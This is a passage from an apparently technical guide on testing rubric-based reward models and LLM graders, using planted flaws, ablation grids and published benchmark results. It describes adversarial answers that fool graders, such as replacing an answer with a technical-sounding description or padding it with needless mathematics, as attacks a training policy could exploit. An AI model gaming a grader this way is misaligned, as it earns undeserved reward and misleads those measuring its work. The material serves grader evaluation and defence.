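| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 85.0% |

Easy accuracy has hardly changed, and most of the progress has been on hard comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an average of 96.0% for its best model. Since the average weights the three accuracies equally, that model's hard accuracy must be at least 88%.

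General-purpose language models used as judges have improved too, though larger models aren't always better. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a judging method averaged 91.5% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 84.2% with a 122-billion-parameter one. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader is as robust as a smaller model from the same family. These scores also may not predict good training results.

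### Pairs chosen to mislead: RubricBench

Neither benchmark gives the reward model a rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a rubric helps and whether it matters who writes it. It uses 1,147 pairs from existing collections, including *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, and leaves out pairs that were too easy.

A pair could qualify because its presentation was misleading, meaning that the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had better formatting, or sounded more confident or professional. A pair could also qualify if the instruction had several requirements, some of them unstated, or if judging the answers depended on flaws in the reasoning and not just the conclusion. Meeting one of these criteria was enough, so presentation doesn't mislead in every pair.

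Human annotators then wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction. They didn't see the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the known winner. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their rubrics. The team compared language models as judges without a rubric, with a rubric the judge had written itself, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
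|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across the seven judges in this comparison, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the judge's own rubrics. The team selected pairs on which superficial judgments go wrong, so scores below 50% without a rubric are less alarming than they look.

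The models' rubrics often missed the point of the task. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the model's rubric rewards a correct calculation, so an answer that assumes 3% wins. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubrics. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32.

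Later attempts to close this gap have had different results. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports reducing it from 24.1 points to 0.3, with a larger gap remaining on safety. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports that a different generator beat the methods it was compared with but stayed 21.77 points behind human rubrics. It also found that one method matched the human criteria less closely than another but picked winners more accurately, so a criterion that no human wrote may still be useful. Until somebody reproduces the better result, developers who use model-written rubrics should expect gaps in them.

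Good rubrics did not remove every error. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric demanded, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. A fixed formula prevents this mistake because the judge no longer decides how much each criterion counts. In another case, both answers met every criterion and the judge made up another to break the tie. A formula would give them equal scores, showing the tester that the rubric had failed to separate them.

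### From picking a winner to checking a score

Most of these benchmarks test whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A rubric grader often scores a single answer, one criterion at a time. The grading prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), for example, tells the model to judge only the given criterion and never to compare the answer with another. Such a grader can pass a pairwise test and still give wrong rewards.

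Suppose a grader gives no points for the lattice criterion whenever the explanation is in a bulleted list. Bulleting then lowers the full answer about ice from 15/15 to 11/15, and lowers a copy that wrongly puts water's greatest density near 0 °C instead of 4 °C from 13/15 to 9/15. The full answer still scores higher than the flawed one when both are in the same format, so a reWordBench-style comparison shows no drop in accuracy. During training, however, the group of answers to one question may contain both formats. A correct bulleted answer would then score 11 points, below an incorrect prose answer with 13. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed reward models' scores considerably while barely affecting accuracy, and they treat the drop in accuracy as a lower bound on the damage.

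Pass-or-fail judgments can be just as unstable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and judge whether it has completed an instruction. Under one kind of rewording, some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, switched between success and failure on more than half of the recordings, even though the robot's behaviour was the same each time.

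Ties are a further complication, because the ice rubric allows only 12 different totals, whereas a reward model can separate two answers by 0.01. *Rubricon* (2026) uses the RubricBench pairs to compare methods of writing rubrics, and scores each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps only comparisons in which the two scores differ by more than 0.10, which left between 1,576 and 2,133 of 3,441 comparisons, depending on the method. This filter is unsuitable for stress tests because it discards the pairs in which a flaw did not lower the score. It would also remove correct results from long rubrics, because failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria lowers the score by only 0.05.

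A more direct approach is to label each mark. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which people marked each criterion as met or not met for a fixed output. Two sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of criteria, and the annotation took about 500 hours. Labeling flawed and neutral variants takes less work because the tester chose the change and usually knows which marks it should affect.

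### The ice question as a score test

To convert a minimal pair into a score test, a tester can take the following steps, here with the wrong temperature as the flaw.

1. Copy the full answer and change "4 °C" to "0 °C", leaving everything else as it is.
2. Write down the expected marks. The full answer should score 15/15, and the copy should fail only the temperature criterion and score 13/15.
3. Give the grader each answer separately, without mentioning the other, and save the mark for every criterion.
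4. Compare each mark with the expected one, then check the totals. Repeat the grading to see whether the marks are stable.

The same steps work for a transformed input, except that no mark should change. They also work for RM-Bench's three styles, but the concise style needs an adjustment. Its answers contain only the key information, and an answer that left out the temperature would deserve fewer points under the ice rubric. The tester therefore has to write a concise version that keeps every fact the rubric requires, and check that the concise version of the wrong answer still contains the planted error.

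The table gives invented results for a grader with two weaknesses. The grader gives no credit for the lattice criterion when the explanation is very short, and it credits the wrong temperature when the answer is in Markdown.

| | Expected score | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 15/15 | 11/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| Answer with 0 °C | 13/15 | 9/15 | 13/15 | 15/15 |

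Under RM-Bench's rules, this grader gets all three easy comparisons right, two of the three normal ones and none of the hard ones, counting ties as failures. This pattern suggests that the grader generally favors elaborate answers, but the saved marks show more specific errors. Only 3 of the 24 marks are wrong: the lattice criterion in both concise answers and the temperature criterion in the Markdown version of the flawed answer. The tester can look at how the lattice criterion is worded for short explanations, and separately at why the grader misses a wrong temperature when the answer is formatted in Markdown.

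## Writing subtly wrong answers and checking their labels

Changing "4 °C" to "0 °C" in an answer is a small edit, and it is obvious which mark should change. Most flaws worth testing are harder to write. For example, making an answer discuss a question without settling it takes several new sentences, and any of them can affect a criterion that the tester meant to leave alone. Testers usually have a language model do the rewriting, so they also need to check whether it followed their instructions.

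Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, describe this work in unusual detail. They train models to answer questions about images, and a language model grades each answer against a rubric written for that question. To see how easily the grader gives undeserved credit, they built an audit set of 1,000 altered answers, with 250 of each of these kinds:

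- *No final answer:* the text looks like an attempt at the problem but never commits to an answer.
- *Irrelevant:* the text is fluent and authoritative but about something else.
- *Wrong but plausible:* the text confidently gives at least one wrong value or name, with coherent reasoning that hides an error.
- *Adversarial:* the text tries to win credit without giving the correct answer.

### Choosing the base answer

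The policy's own answers are the natural starting point, because the grader will read similar text throughout training. Yu and colleagues started from the answers in their grader's test set, where several frontier models had already voted on the mark for each criterion.

The drawback is that a policy may rarely meet every criterion early in training, and a tester can't break a criterion that the base answer already fails. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, avoided this by checking a reference answer against expert-written criteria and revising it until it met them all. That leaves more criteria to break, but the result may read less like the policy's work. A reasonable compromise is to keep the policy's answer unchanged and target only the criteria it meets.

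The policy's natural mistakes are also useful for testing. Lyu and colleagues measured most of their graders on 1,000 of the policy's answers, half correct and half wrong. A tester can keep a similar set alongside the answers with planted flaws and compare the two.

### Choosing the flaw

The simplest operators are fixed rules, such as "replace the first number in the text". They are easy to run and repeatable, and a program can confirm that they worked. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) applied this rule to 50 Turkish sentences but deliberately skipped the edit in 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 skipped edits.

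That comparison can't validate wrong answers written by a model, because they differ from the correct answer even when something has gone wrong. Ballı accidentally applied a five-token limit, meant for the graders' one-letter verdicts, to a model that was writing wrong answers in Turkish, which cut many of the answers to a few words. One grader then picked the correct answer in only 64% of the Turkish pairs, compared with 96% on an English set. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 pairs to 500, and disappeared when Ballı corrected the limit. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition and checking their lengths before calculating any statistics.

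Simple rules can't write a convincing misconception, and a string comparison can confirm only that the text changed, not that it got worse. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, gave a language model four operators: reverse a cause and its effect, omit a crucial detail, swap a name or number for a related one, or flip a logical condition. In one omission, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user. The model also had to log each change and rate how hard it would be for a reader to spot. The log speeds up manual checks, and the ratings let a tester report subtle and obvious errors separately.

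Testers can invent operators or derive them from real weak answers. In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived 201 operators from the weaker answers to 1,000 tasks, and these worked better than operators that a model made up for each task. But operators derived this way cover only errors that have already occurred, and a policy may produce new ones. Yu and colleagues therefore searched for attacks that fooled their grader and kept three. The first replaces the answer with a technical-sounding description of it. The second presents pages of needless mathematics with a claim that it simplifies to the right result. The third gives sound reasoning but selects the wrong option.

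A tester must also decide how many flaws to put in each answer. A single flaw makes it clear which criterion the grader misjudged, but answers with several flaws may be more like real bad answers. Qian and colleagues tried both, and counted a grader as correct only if it identified every broken criterion and no others.

| Grader | One broken criterion | Several, same part of the rubric | Several, different parts |
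|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.8% | 11.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.9% | 14.2% | 40.6% |

The figures are low partly because the measure is strict, counting an answer only if every mark is right. A grader that is right on 90% of criteria, with independent errors, gets all ten marks right for only 35% of answers. But both graders did much worse when the flaws were in the same part of the rubric, so testers who have already tried single flaws should try combinations of related ones next.

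For long documents, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses three flawed copies of each scientific paper. Each copy has four errors of different types, arranged so that nearly every type appears once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. A clean fourth copy is used to measure false alarms. The severity levels are comparable only within a type, because a "subtle" citation error may be much easier to find than a "subtle" mathematical one.

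### Rewriting the answer and labelling every criterion

For every kind of answer except the adversarial ones, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the question, the original answer, the rubric with its reference values and a description of the flaw. The model rewrote the answer, then marked its own rewrite as a strict human grader would. For each criterion, it recorded the exact value the answer stated, or left a blank if there was none. It also gave no, half or full credit, with a short reason.

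The instructions allowed an altered answer to meet some of the rubric's criteria. An answer can reach a wrong conclusion from several correct facts, and those facts still deserve credit. If the tester labelled the whole answer as deserving no credit, the grader's correct decisions to credit those facts would count as false positives.

The ice question shows what such a label looks like. The base answer contains this sentence:

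*In ice, hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice, with more space between them than in liquid water.*

The altered answer replaces it with this one and leaves everything else alone:

*In ice, covalent bonds between the molecules hold them in an open lattice, with more space between them than in liquid water.*

The new sentence is wrong because covalent bonds join the atoms inside a water molecule, while hydrogen bonds act between molecules. It still has the right structure and length, and most of the right words.

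| Criterion | What the altered answer states | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is less dense than water and takes up about 9% more volume | Both facts | Met | 5 |
| Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice | An open lattice, but with covalent bonds between the molecules | Not met | 0 |
| Water is densest near 4 °C | The correct temperature | Met | 2 |
| The answer blames trapped air | Nothing about air | Not met, so the answer keeps the points | 4 |
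| Total out of 15 | | | 11 |

Deleting the whole lattice explanation would also reduce the score to 11/15, but a grader that looks for the word "lattice" would catch that deletion and miss the covalent bonds.

### Checking the label

The model that rewrites an answer can fail to introduce the intended error, introduce a different one or mislabel the result, so its output needs a separate check. In Yu and colleagues' audit, two independent language models checked whether the marks fitted the altered answer and whether the answer had the intended flaw. The team discarded any answer that failed.

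Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used both a model and people to check planted defects. The defects were in descriptions of programming tasks, but the same checks would work for answers. GPT-5-mini wrote 6,573 defective descriptions, and a Qwen model, chosen partly because it came from a different family, judged whether each one had the intended defect and read naturally. If less than 85% of a batch had the intended defect, the team read the failures and improved the instructions. Three researchers then independently checked 100 descriptions and rated 97% as having the right defect and 86% as natural. Omissions were the hardest defects to write. The Qwen model accepted 85% to 89% of them, compared with at least 98% for the other defects, and rated only 61% of the omissions in competitive programming problems as natural.

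A label check should also catch equivalent mutants, which are altered answers that the intended flaw doesn't make worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 96 of their altered answers and found that 59 of the 64 answers to technical and other demanding questions were definitely wrong, but only 19 of the 32 creative writing answers were. Changing a character's name, for example, may not make a story worse. The team left creative writing out of its main results, and anyone testing a grader on open-ended tasks should expect the same difficulty.

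Other cases are ambiguous. Suppose a model told to corrupt the 9% figure writes that ice is "about 8% less dense" than water. This is true and equivalent to about 9% more volume, but a strict reader could still refuse credit because the answer never gives the volume. The tester should discard this variant or reword the criterion, since they would learn little about the grader from either mark.

Qian and colleagues also marked every altered answer against the full rubric and kept it only if its marks changed on the targeted criteria and no others. They revised edits that failed this check and discarded those that revision didn't fix. They obtained 1,498 answers with one broken criterion, 1,482 with several in the same part of the rubric and 1,409 with several in different parts, all from a set of 1,500 questions.

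The model that checks the labels should not be the grader under test. If the grader overlooks the word "covalent", it will also overlook it as a checker and report that the lattice criterion is still met. The tester will then discard the variant as a failed edit and never discover the weakness. A checker from the same model family may make the same mistake. Having a person review disputed labels is therefore safer than automatically deleting the variants, though it takes longer.

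The writer and the grader should also come from different model families. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that graders favour their own answers and those of related models even when the criteria are objective. In the worst case, GPT-5 was up to 20 times more likely to overrate its own outputs than those of unrelated models. If GPT-5 graded flawed variants it had written, this leniency could hide the effect of the flaws. Hiding the author's name is unlikely to help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, telling graders who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

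### Removing accidental correct answers and balancing the set

A rewritten answer can still contain the fact that the rewrite was meant to remove. Suppose the full answer about ice ends with "as ice melts, some of these hydrogen bonds break". The model changes the sentence about the lattice but misses this one, so the altered answer names both kinds of bond, and a grader could reasonably credit the lattice criterion. To catch such cases, a tester can search the altered text for "hydrogen bond" and read every match. Yu and colleagues used simple programs to remove altered answers that accidentally included the target answer.

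The search can't settle every case. Some answers mention the correct value several times in their working but never commit to a final answer. They deserve credit if the criterion only requires mentioning the value, but not if it requires committing to it, and the rubric should make clear which is required.

The last step is to balance the set. Flaws that are easy to write pass the checks more often, so without a quota they would dominate the average. Yu and colleagues drew 250 answers of each kind and took at most one altered answer from each question, so that a single odd question couldn't count four times. Each kind of flaw therefore appears on different questions, which makes the kinds harder to compare. A tester with only a few questions may prefer to make every variant from every base answer, as in the plan for the ice question, and report the results for each question separately.

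### What the audit found

Yu and colleagues' grader doesn't normally see the image. If a criterion has an exact answer, such as a time or an option letter, the grader copies the value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. For other criteria, the grader reads a written reference and decides how much credit to give. The team then showed the grader the image, showed it the target answers, or removed the program and let the grader judge everything. The last four columns of the table give the false-positive rate for each kind of altered answer.

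| Setting | Accuracy on regular answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Grader sees the target answer | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to compare values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on regular answers varies by only 0.7 points across the four settings, and the version without the program scores highest. However, that version gave undeserved credit about 31% more often than the default when there was no final answer, and 18% more often on adversarial answers. A developer who looked only at regular answers might miss this and remove the program to simplify the system.

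When the grader was given the image, the false-positive rate for missing final answers rose by 2.6 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that the grader solved the problem from the image and filled in the missing answer. A text-only grader could do the same if it is given a source document or is strong in the subject.

Showing the target answer did more damage, mostly on the criteria where the grader has to copy a value. False positives on those criteria rose from 10.5% to 15.9% for answers with no final answer, and from 21.4% to 27.6% for adversarial answers, probably because the grader sometimes copied the target instead of looking for a value in the answer. On the other criteria, false positives rose by only 1.5 and 1.8 points, presumably because the grader already sees a written reference for those.

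The program does not prevent all undeserved credit. In the default setting, adversarial answers received undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria with a program and 13.7% of those without one. The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't mean that the program does harm. But the program can only compare what the grader gives it. If an answer works out two possible solutions and chooses the wrong one, the grader may copy the right one, and the program will accept it.

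In one of the team's examples, the question asks which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The altered answer describes "the main heat exchange vessel" and adds that its exact name depends on the diagram, but never names the boiler. The grader found no name to copy, so the program gave no credit. When the grader judged the answer directly, it gave full credit because the description matched a boiler. The answer's label is debatable, since some teachers would accept the description.

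In another, less ambiguous example, the question was which book on a price list is cheapest. The altered answer quotes the prices, adds contour integrals and concludes that it is "the book encoded by the minimal eigenvalue of the price matrix". When judging directly, the grader again gave full credit, because the answer had mentioned the $10 price of the book about Asia.

Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The test set had about three criteria per question, so one percentage point represents at most roughly eight criteria for each kind of flaw. The adversarial rate comes from attacks the team searched for, so it shows what a policy could exploit, not how often ordinary answers contain such tricks.

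### Making planted errors realistic

An altered answer is of little use if its error is too obvious. Every version of Yu and colleagues' grader rejected nearly all the irrelevant answers, so such answers are a sensible minimum test but can't help a developer choose between the versions.

Obvious errors often result from edits that remove too much. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a question about which of three numbers is prime, with a criterion that requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. An edit to break that criterion deletes both steps and leaves only "Answer: (C)". The result fails the criterion, but it also has no justification left, so a grader could mark it down without considering the number of steps. The team also generates the best answer it can that still fails the criterion, such as a correct one-step explanation. Testers can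 ask for flawed variants in the same way.

The opposite problem is an edit that leaves traces of the rewriting model's style. A tester can control for this by having the same model rewrite the base answer without adding a flaw, and comparing the flawed variant with that rewrite. A blind test can show whether any traces remain. In *CORRECT* (2025), a study of errors in multi-agent AI systems, people read an equal mix of records with injected and genuine errors. They judged 47.1% of the injected errors and 42.3% of the genuine ones to be genuine, so they could not tell the two apart.

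Errors that look genuine may still be easier or harder to find than real ones. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the planted errors when asked simply to improve the answer, but only 70% of the problems real users had complained about. This suggests that the planted errors were easier, but the same model had written them, and the team's automatic measure of success was much less reliable on the real complaints.

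*DataTrace* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tests whether AI agents can find the cause of faults in data-processing systems, and GPT-5 found 43% of the injected causes but 70% of the real ones. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, which gives weak support for using planted flaws to compare graders. But there were only ten real incidents, and none of their faults belonged to the families that the researchers had injected.

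Testers can measure that kind of mismatch directly. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that, in 100 multiplication traces where a model had made calculation errors, nearly all of the errors also appeared among the injected ones. Training on the injected errors still failed to teach the models to correct themselves, so this overlap did not make them a full substitute for real errors. Exact matches are unrealistic for prose, so a tester working on a rubric grader could instead collect 50 wrong answers from the policy, describe the flaw in each and count how many fit an existing operator. Any flaw that fits none of them could be the basis for a new operator.

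## Breaking one criterion at a time

A tester learns more from the grader's mark on each criterion of an altered answer than from the total, as in the covalent-bond example. The tester can also break the criteria one at a time. For each criterion in the rubric, they write a variant that fails only that criterion, then have the grader mark it on all the criteria. The marks go into a grid with a row for each variant and a column for each criterion. Researchers call an experiment that removes one component at a time an *ablation*, so this is an ablation grid.

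Each variant breaks one criterion. A reliable grader should give 0 for that criterion and the same marks as the full answer for all the others. The table shows invented results for a less reliable grader, with the marks that should be 0 in bold along the diagonal.

| Variant | Density (5) | Lattice (4) | 4 °C (2) | Doesn't blame trapped air (4) | Total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
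| Full answer | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 9% figure deleted | **5** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| Lattice explanation deleted | 5 | **0** | 2 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 °C sentence deleted | 5 | 0 | **0** | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Trapped air blamed | 5 | 0 | 2 | **4** | 11 | 11 |

*A silent diagonal cell.* The density mark stays at 5 after the 9% figure is removed. If the label check confirmed that the edit broke the criterion, the grader missed the flaw. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a complementary test that changes the criterion instead of the answer. The researchers had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Every mark should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in one set of pairs and 32.2% in another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, but a grader that often gives the same mark for a criterion and its opposite can't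 be relying much on the criterion's wording.

Deleting the 4 °C sentence also caused spill-over: the answer lost its lattice points, although the lattice explanation was intact. One flaw may have lowered the grader's marks for the rest of the answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. The deleted sentence may also have contained something the lattice criterion required, or the grader's marks may vary between runs. To narrow this down, the tester can grade the full answer again, then grade a copy that only rewords the 4 °C sentence. If the lattice mark falls for the reworded copy too, the missing fact is not the cause.

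If a full-mark answer's flawed variant also totals 15/15, the grader missed the flaw, because the variant had no marks to gain elsewhere. With a weaker base answer, a gain on one criterion can cancel out a loss on another. For example, an answer that blames trapped air should score 11/15, and 7/15 once the lattice explanation is removed. If the grader notices the missing explanation but now overlooks the trapped air, the total stays at 11/15. A correct total can also hide errors. In the last row of the table, the grader overlooked the trapped air and wrongly refused the lattice criterion. Both are worth 4 points, so the total was still correct.

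### Six ways to break a criterion

The edit should be as small as possible. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues tell the editing model to make the target criterion fail, keep all the others satisfied and stop as soon as the target fails. If an attempt goes wrong, the model receives feedback and edits the same source answer again.

The six operators below are small edits that each break a criterion in a different way. They follow six patterns that Mahmoud and colleagues found among the criteria that graders wrongly credited during training. No criterion in the ice rubric asks for a list, so the second row uses an extra 3-point criterion, "names three effects of water expanding as it freezes". With that criterion added, a full answer scores 18/18.

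| Operator | Full answer | Variant | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one of two required facts | Ice is less dense than water and takes up about 9% more volume. | Ice is less dense than water. | 10/15 |
| Shorten a required list | The expansion bursts pipes, cracks rocks and breaks up roads. | The expansion bursts pipes and cracks rocks. | 15/18 |
| Imply a claim without stating it | Water is densest near 4 °C. | In winter, the water at the bottom of a deep lake stays near 4 °C. | 13/15 |
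| Remove the reason behind a claim | In ice, hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice. | In ice, the molecules sit in an open lattice. | 11/15 |
| Substitute a related but different concept | In ice, hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice. | In ice, surface tension holds the molecules in an open lattice. | 11/15 |
| Keep the topic but omit the claim | In ice, hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice. | Hydrogen bonds are important to the structure of ice. | 11/15 |

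An answer that omits the volume figure should lose all 5 points for density, but a grader that gives full credit for meeting half the criterion scores it 15/15 instead of 10/15. The reward is then 1.00 instead of 0.67, so the policy gets no extra reward for including the figure.

Telling the grader to check every part may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues told their grader to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of it, but accepting one of two required parts was still the most common of the six errors. Their prompt makes an exception for lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. An answer naming only one effect would therefore meet a criterion worded "names effects including burst pipes, cracked rocks and broken roads", so the extra ice criterion has to include the word "three".

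The lake sentence tests whether the grader fills in missing steps. A reader who knows that the densest water sinks can work out that water is densest near 4 °C, but the answer never states this. Some teachers would give credit for the implied fact, so the criterion should specify whether the answer has to state it. The last variant keeps the words "hydrogen bonds" and "ice" without describing the lattice, so it helps catch graders that match key terms.

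### An early test with one overall score

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan et al., 2024) describes an early test of this kind, called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged the answers in 22 ways. Two of these resemble the operators above: "remove fact" deletes a fact the answer needs, and "do less" leaves out part of what the prompt asked for. Students checked the edits by hand. The final set had 1,884 flawed answers and 516 neutral ones.

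The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the grader, changed its score after an edit. The plain prompt asked for an explanation and a score. The other prompt added a rubric, which was a three-level scoring guide rather than a list of facts specific to the question.

| Prompt | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | Neutral edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
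| With a rubric | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 4% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simpler prompts worked better, because the plain prompt reacted to more of the flaws. But it also changed the score after 29% of the harmless edits. Subtracting each prompt's rate of score changes on harmless edits from its rate on factual flaws leaves 17 percentage points for the plain prompt and 23 for the rubric. The rubric also does better on instructions and reasoning, but not on long-form writing. This correction is rough because the team reports one harmless-edit rate for all four kinds of task, but it suggests that much of the plain prompt's apparent sensitivity to flaws was instability in its scores.

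The three-level scale probably hid some flaws. When the team switched to five levels, the grader caught slightly more of them. In some cases, the grader mentioned the planted error in its explanation but gave the same score, so explanations are worth saving along with scores.

GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, but the low scores in Qian and colleagues' test show that newer graders still often fail to get every cell in a row of the grid right.

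### Halo effects between criteria

FBI's overall scores couldn't show whether a flaw affected the right criterion. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) had already introduced 34 edits, each targeting one criterion, to test automatic measures of text quality. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) then tested language models on a full grid of 18 kinds of edit and 11 criteria. The texts were mostly short, such as summaries of conversations. The table shows part of the grid for GPT-3.5, with the average points lost on a five-point scale. Bold marks the criterion each edit targets.

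| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Informativeness | Freedom from contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | **3.65** | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | **0.11** | 0.05 |
| Change facts so that they contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | **3.68** |

Deleting a sentence barely changed any of the scores, even though human annotators thought it made the text less informative. Contradicting the source lowered the grammar score by nearly 3 points, although the edit hadn't changed the grammar. Misspelling words had a clearer effect on the criterion it targeted, but it also lowered the score for freedom from contradiction.

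GPT-4, the stronger model, caught more of the flaws on the criteria they targeted than GPT-3.5 did, but it also had more spill-over. Telling the models to judge only the given criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. These criteria describe broad qualities, however, and the halo effect is probably weaker for a criterion that requires a single fact.

People show halo effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a residual correlation to measure how strongly marks for different traits of the same essay moved together. The 12 models averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of essays with matched scoring scales, no model exceeded the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The researchers consider the comparison with people unresolved, because it depends on the scale and how they calibrate it. The wide range among models matters more to a tester, because it means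 that one grader's result can't be assumed to apply to another.

### Grading criteria together or separately

A developer can send the whole rubric in one request or make a separate request for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, recommend separate requests to reduce halo effects. This is plausible, since a grader that sees one criterion has fewer judgments to mix up. But Hu and colleagues found halo effects even with prompts that asked about one criterion at a time, where the grader still read the whole text, including its flaws.

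Direct comparisons show little difference in accuracy between grading criteria jointly and grading them in separate requests. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on medical answers, switching to separate requests changed the graders' agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. In a larger comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three low-cost models mark 5,003 criteria from nine sets of texts both ways. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed the two methods to be within 5 points of each other and 7 were inconclusive. In the other four, joint grading was about 6 points more accurate in two and 4.5 to 5.3 points less accurate in two. All four came from sets that mostly use graded levels rather than yes-or-no criteria.

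Grading each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as grading them jointly, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, partly because the models reason about each criterion either way. Separate grading also loses fewer marks when a request fails. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 24 marks when five joint requests failed, but only nine marks when nine separate requests failed.

These comparisons measured agreement on ordinary answers, which may not reveal a halo effect or a preference for length. A grid shows a halo effect more directly. A sensible approach is to start with joint grading, run the grid, and repeat any row that has spill-over with separate requests. If the spill-over disappears, separate grading is probably worth the extra requests. Otherwise, the developer needs clearer criteria or a different grader.

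### Partial credit and compound criteria

An answer with one of the two density facts is better than an answer with neither, but all-or-nothing marking gives them the same score. With half credit, deleting the 9% figure would lower the score by 2.5 points, to 12.5/15. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of complex tasks, allows this kind of partial credit in its rubric design rules.

But partial credit makes the grader choose between more levels. In a test of *Autorubric* on 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with graded levels, where it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against generalizing from this result, because the test had only one yes-or-no criterion and the graded ones covered vaguer qualities such as helpfulness. Partial credit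 also means more work for the tester, who has to decide the correct mark for each incomplete version.

Splitting the criterion often works better. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating and repairing rubrics, requires each criterion to check one requirement, state the facts needed to judge it and not overlap with the others. The density criterion could become "ice is less dense than water" (3 points) and "ice takes up about 9% more volume than water" (2 points). An answer with the figure deleted would then score 13/15 instead of 10/15, and the grader could no longer give full credit when an answer meets only half of the criterion. Splitting does reward incomplete answers more generously, but the developer can give the figure more weight if it is essential.

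Some compound criteria lose their meaning when split. If the lattice criterion were split into "mentions hydrogen bonds" and "mentions an open lattice", an answer saying that hydrogen bonds destroy water's open lattice as it freezes would earn both marks. When a criterion is about how two things are connected, it's better to keep it whole and test it with operators that remove the reason or replace it with another.

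### Criteria that can't fail alone

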